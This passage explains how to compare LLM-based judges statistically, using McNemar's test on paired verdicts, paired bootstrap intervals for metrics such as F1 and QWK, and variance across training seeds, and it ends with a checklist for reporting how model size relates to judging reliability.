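When two judges mark the same items, a paired test is much more sensitive than a comparison of their overall accuracies. In an invented example, a small judge is right on 430 of 500 items and a large one on 445. If they had judged separate sets of items, this 3-point gap could easily arise by chance (p = 0.15).

Suppose a large judge and a small judge score the same 500 items, and both are right on 420 and both wrong on 45. McNemar's test compares them using only the other 35 items, where the large judge alone is right on 25 and the small judge alone is right on 10. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.7% of the time.

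It works for verdicts that are right or wrong, but not directly for measures like F1 or QWK, which depend on the whole set of items. For those, researchers can use a paired bootstrap. A program draws a random sample of test items with replacement, scores both judges on it, and records the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval.

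The interval also helps to distinguish a tie from an unclear result. On general text, Christou and Tsoumakas's tuned 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen and their 3-billion-parameter Llama tuned on mixed data differed by 0.001, with an interval of −0.002 to 0.005. That is a tie on these datasets for almost any practical purpose. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4 31B in essay scoring is unclear because its interval includes zero but extends to 0.061. To claim that two judges are equivalent, researchers should decide in advance how large a gap they would ignore, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions.

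Neither test accounts for chance differences between training runs. A second run with a different random seed can produce a slightly better or worse judge, so Christou and Tsoumakas treat differences of under three points as only suggestive. Their 30 tuned models took about 600 hours on one consumer graphics card, so three runs of each would take about 75 days on the same card. Repeating the runs only for the models behind the main claim would take much less time.

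A sound report on size and reliability would therefore include:

- total and active parameters for every model, with the source of each count, and no guessed sizes in the trend
- separate results for each family, with several sizes from the same release
- tuned and untuned scores for both small and large models, or a statement of which are missing
- who labelled the training and test items, and how closely those labels match people's
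- the paired difference between judges with its interval, and the spread over repeated training runs
- the share of unreadable verdicts, and any results left out of the analysis
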